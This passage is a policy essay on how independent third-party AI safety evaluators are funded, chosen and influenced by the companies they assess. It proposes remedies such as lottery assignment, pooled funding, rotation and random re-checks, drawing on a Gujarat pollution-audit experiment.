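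OpenAI pays outside assessors in money or subsidised computing power and says that payment never depends on whether the results are favourable, according to a summary of its policy by the marketing firm Stan Ventures. But a company can still hire someone more agreeable next time. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University, told CNBC (2026) that an auditor must be able to publish an unfavourable report without losing business. In Dyck and colleagues' study, auditors who exposed frauds often lost the client.

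### METR's independence

METR accepts no payment from the companies it assesses, so no AI company could bankrupt it by cancelling an evaluation. Its donors gave $13.6 million in 2024, according to CNBC, and have since promised much more. It also reports a small contract to advise the European Commission's AI Office (METR).

Critics still question METR's independence. One of them, David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, points to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, AFP reports. One such tie is through the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose recommendations have led to donations to METR. The fund's main backer is Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who led an early investment in Anthropic. METR's published ban on donations from AI company employees doesn't mention investors.

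It is unclear which way such a tie would bias METR. Tallinn gains financially if Anthropic succeeds, but he has also signed a public call to pause the training of the most powerful AI systems. METR's published work is better evidence about its independence. METR has found Anthropic's reasoning inadequate and the company's public risk report too reassuring, and an evaluator under Anthropic's influence would probably have avoided such criticism.

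METR's account of its spring pilot is less comforting, because METR took no payment but still let its need for good relations influence what it published. A reader commented under METR's summary that "the evaluator needs the relationship more than the company needs the evaluation".

The Hugging Face investigation had a similar problem. METR and Redwood changed the structure, emphasis and tone of their report after hearing from OpenAI, according to Reuters. They stood by the findings, but said that in drafting and redacting the report they took account of the risk that a harsh one would deter companies from inviting outsiders in after the next serious incident. That is a respectable reason, since a report that ended all access might leave the public worse off. But a company that is free to refuse the next investigation can influence a report without asking for anything.

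Evaluators may be gaining bargaining power with the companies. After the incidents of 2026, the White House accord and California's lawsuit, the companies need credible evaluators more than they did in the spring. METR obtained much better terms at Anthropic in October than in the pilot, but it could lose bargaining power if public attention fades.

### Donors and allegiances of outside watchers

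Scorecard makers and volunteers avoid part of this problem. A company can't choose who reads its public documents, and it can't withdraw access from people who never had it. But outsiders can have their own loyalties.

The Future of Life Institute's opinions are a more plausible source of bias in its index than its donors are. Tallinn co-founded the institute and invested in Anthropic, which came first in the index, but Anthropic also came first on AI Lab Watch, which had no funding. Elon Musk gave the institute $10 million in 2015, and the index gave his company xAI an F in 2026. Neither case suggests that donors buy grades. The institute does campaign for strict limits on AI, and its index gives companies credit for supporting one of its causes. Readers can allow for those opinions because the institute publishes its indicators.

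Tallinn has links to both METR, an embedded evaluator, and the Future of Life Institute, which publishes an outside scorecard. So when two such groups agree, they are not always unconnected.

Most volunteers have no donors, but they may be biased for other reasons. Someone who earns a company's bounties by finding flaws may hesitate to embarrass it in public, and an amateur critic may hope for a job there. Users can be loyal to a product or hostile to its owner. These biases matter less when volunteers disagree with one another and publish evidence that others can check. The Community Notes formula is based on this idea. An embedded evaluator's bias is harder to correct because few other people can see the same records.

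### Remedies

The Gujarat experiment combined several protections. AI evaluators have fewer:

| Arrangement | Who chooses the watcher? | Who pays? | Rotation | Re-checks | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gujarat experiment | A lottery | A central fund | Three-year limit | 20% of readings | Full report to the regulator |
| METR at Anthropic | Anthropic | METR's donors | None announced | None announced | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
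| Accenture at Anthropic | Anthropic | Anthropic | None announced | None announced | More limited than METR's |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's policy allows payment | None announced | None announced | Two reports, with redactions and limits on using staff conversations |
| Transluce at OpenAI | OpenAI | OpenAI's policy allows payment | None announced | None announced | Nothing about models used only internally |
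| Licensed verifiers under the proposed FRONTIER Act | The developer, from a licensed list | The developer | Left to later rules | The government may order them | Full report to the government, redacted copy to the public |

No AI arrangement assigns evaluators at random. Doing so would be harder than in Gujarat, where dozens of firms could measure the same pollutants, because only a few organisations can assess biological risks, for example, and companies want to know who will see their secrets. A company could clear every qualified evaluator in advance, and an outside body could then draw lots among those with the right expertise. The company could object to a particular evaluator for a stated reason, such as work for a competitor, but not because the evaluator's last report was harsh.

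Pooled funding would be easier. Anthropic says that funding for evaluations should eventually come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC. Companies seeking trillion-dollar valuations could easily afford a levy to cover even high-assurance audits. Someone independent would have to distribute the money, because companies that controlled the fund could use it to reward leniency, as they can when they pay directly.

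Rotation has a bigger drawback. New evaluators would be less attached to the people they assess, but they would have to learn the company's systems, and departing evaluators would take their knowledge with them. Replacing a third of the team each year would limit both problems. In a team of six, two would leave and four would stay to train the newcomers. A different organisation should supply the replacements, or the team could remain loyal to an employer that needs the company's cooperation.

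Re-checks of AI evaluators would have to work differently from those in Gujarat, because an evaluator might publish only two reports a year. In Gujarat, each plant had a 20% chance of a repeat measurement, so an auditor who falsified readings at ten plants had an 89% chance (1 − 0.8¹⁰) of at least one re-check. If a second team re-examined each of the AI evaluator's reports with the same 20% probability, the first re-check would take two and a half years on average.

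It would be better for a second team to re-check part of every report. The team could pick ten factual claims at random and compare them with the company's original records. It could also look for important evidence that the evaluator left out, because the choices METR described in its pilot concerned what to omit. Anthropic expects AI companies to use several evaluators at once in the long term, so a second team may eventually be available. It would need access to the same records and the freedom to disagree with the first evaluator.

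A right to publish protects evaluators who want to criticise a company. It does less for those who withhold criticism because they want to be invited again, so it works best when the company can't refuse them. The law could ensure this by requiring companies to admit evaluators chosen by someone else. Someone would also have to act on the reports. Gujarat's factories reduced their pollution when auditors became more honest, but those auditors reported to a regulator that could cut off the factories' electricity.
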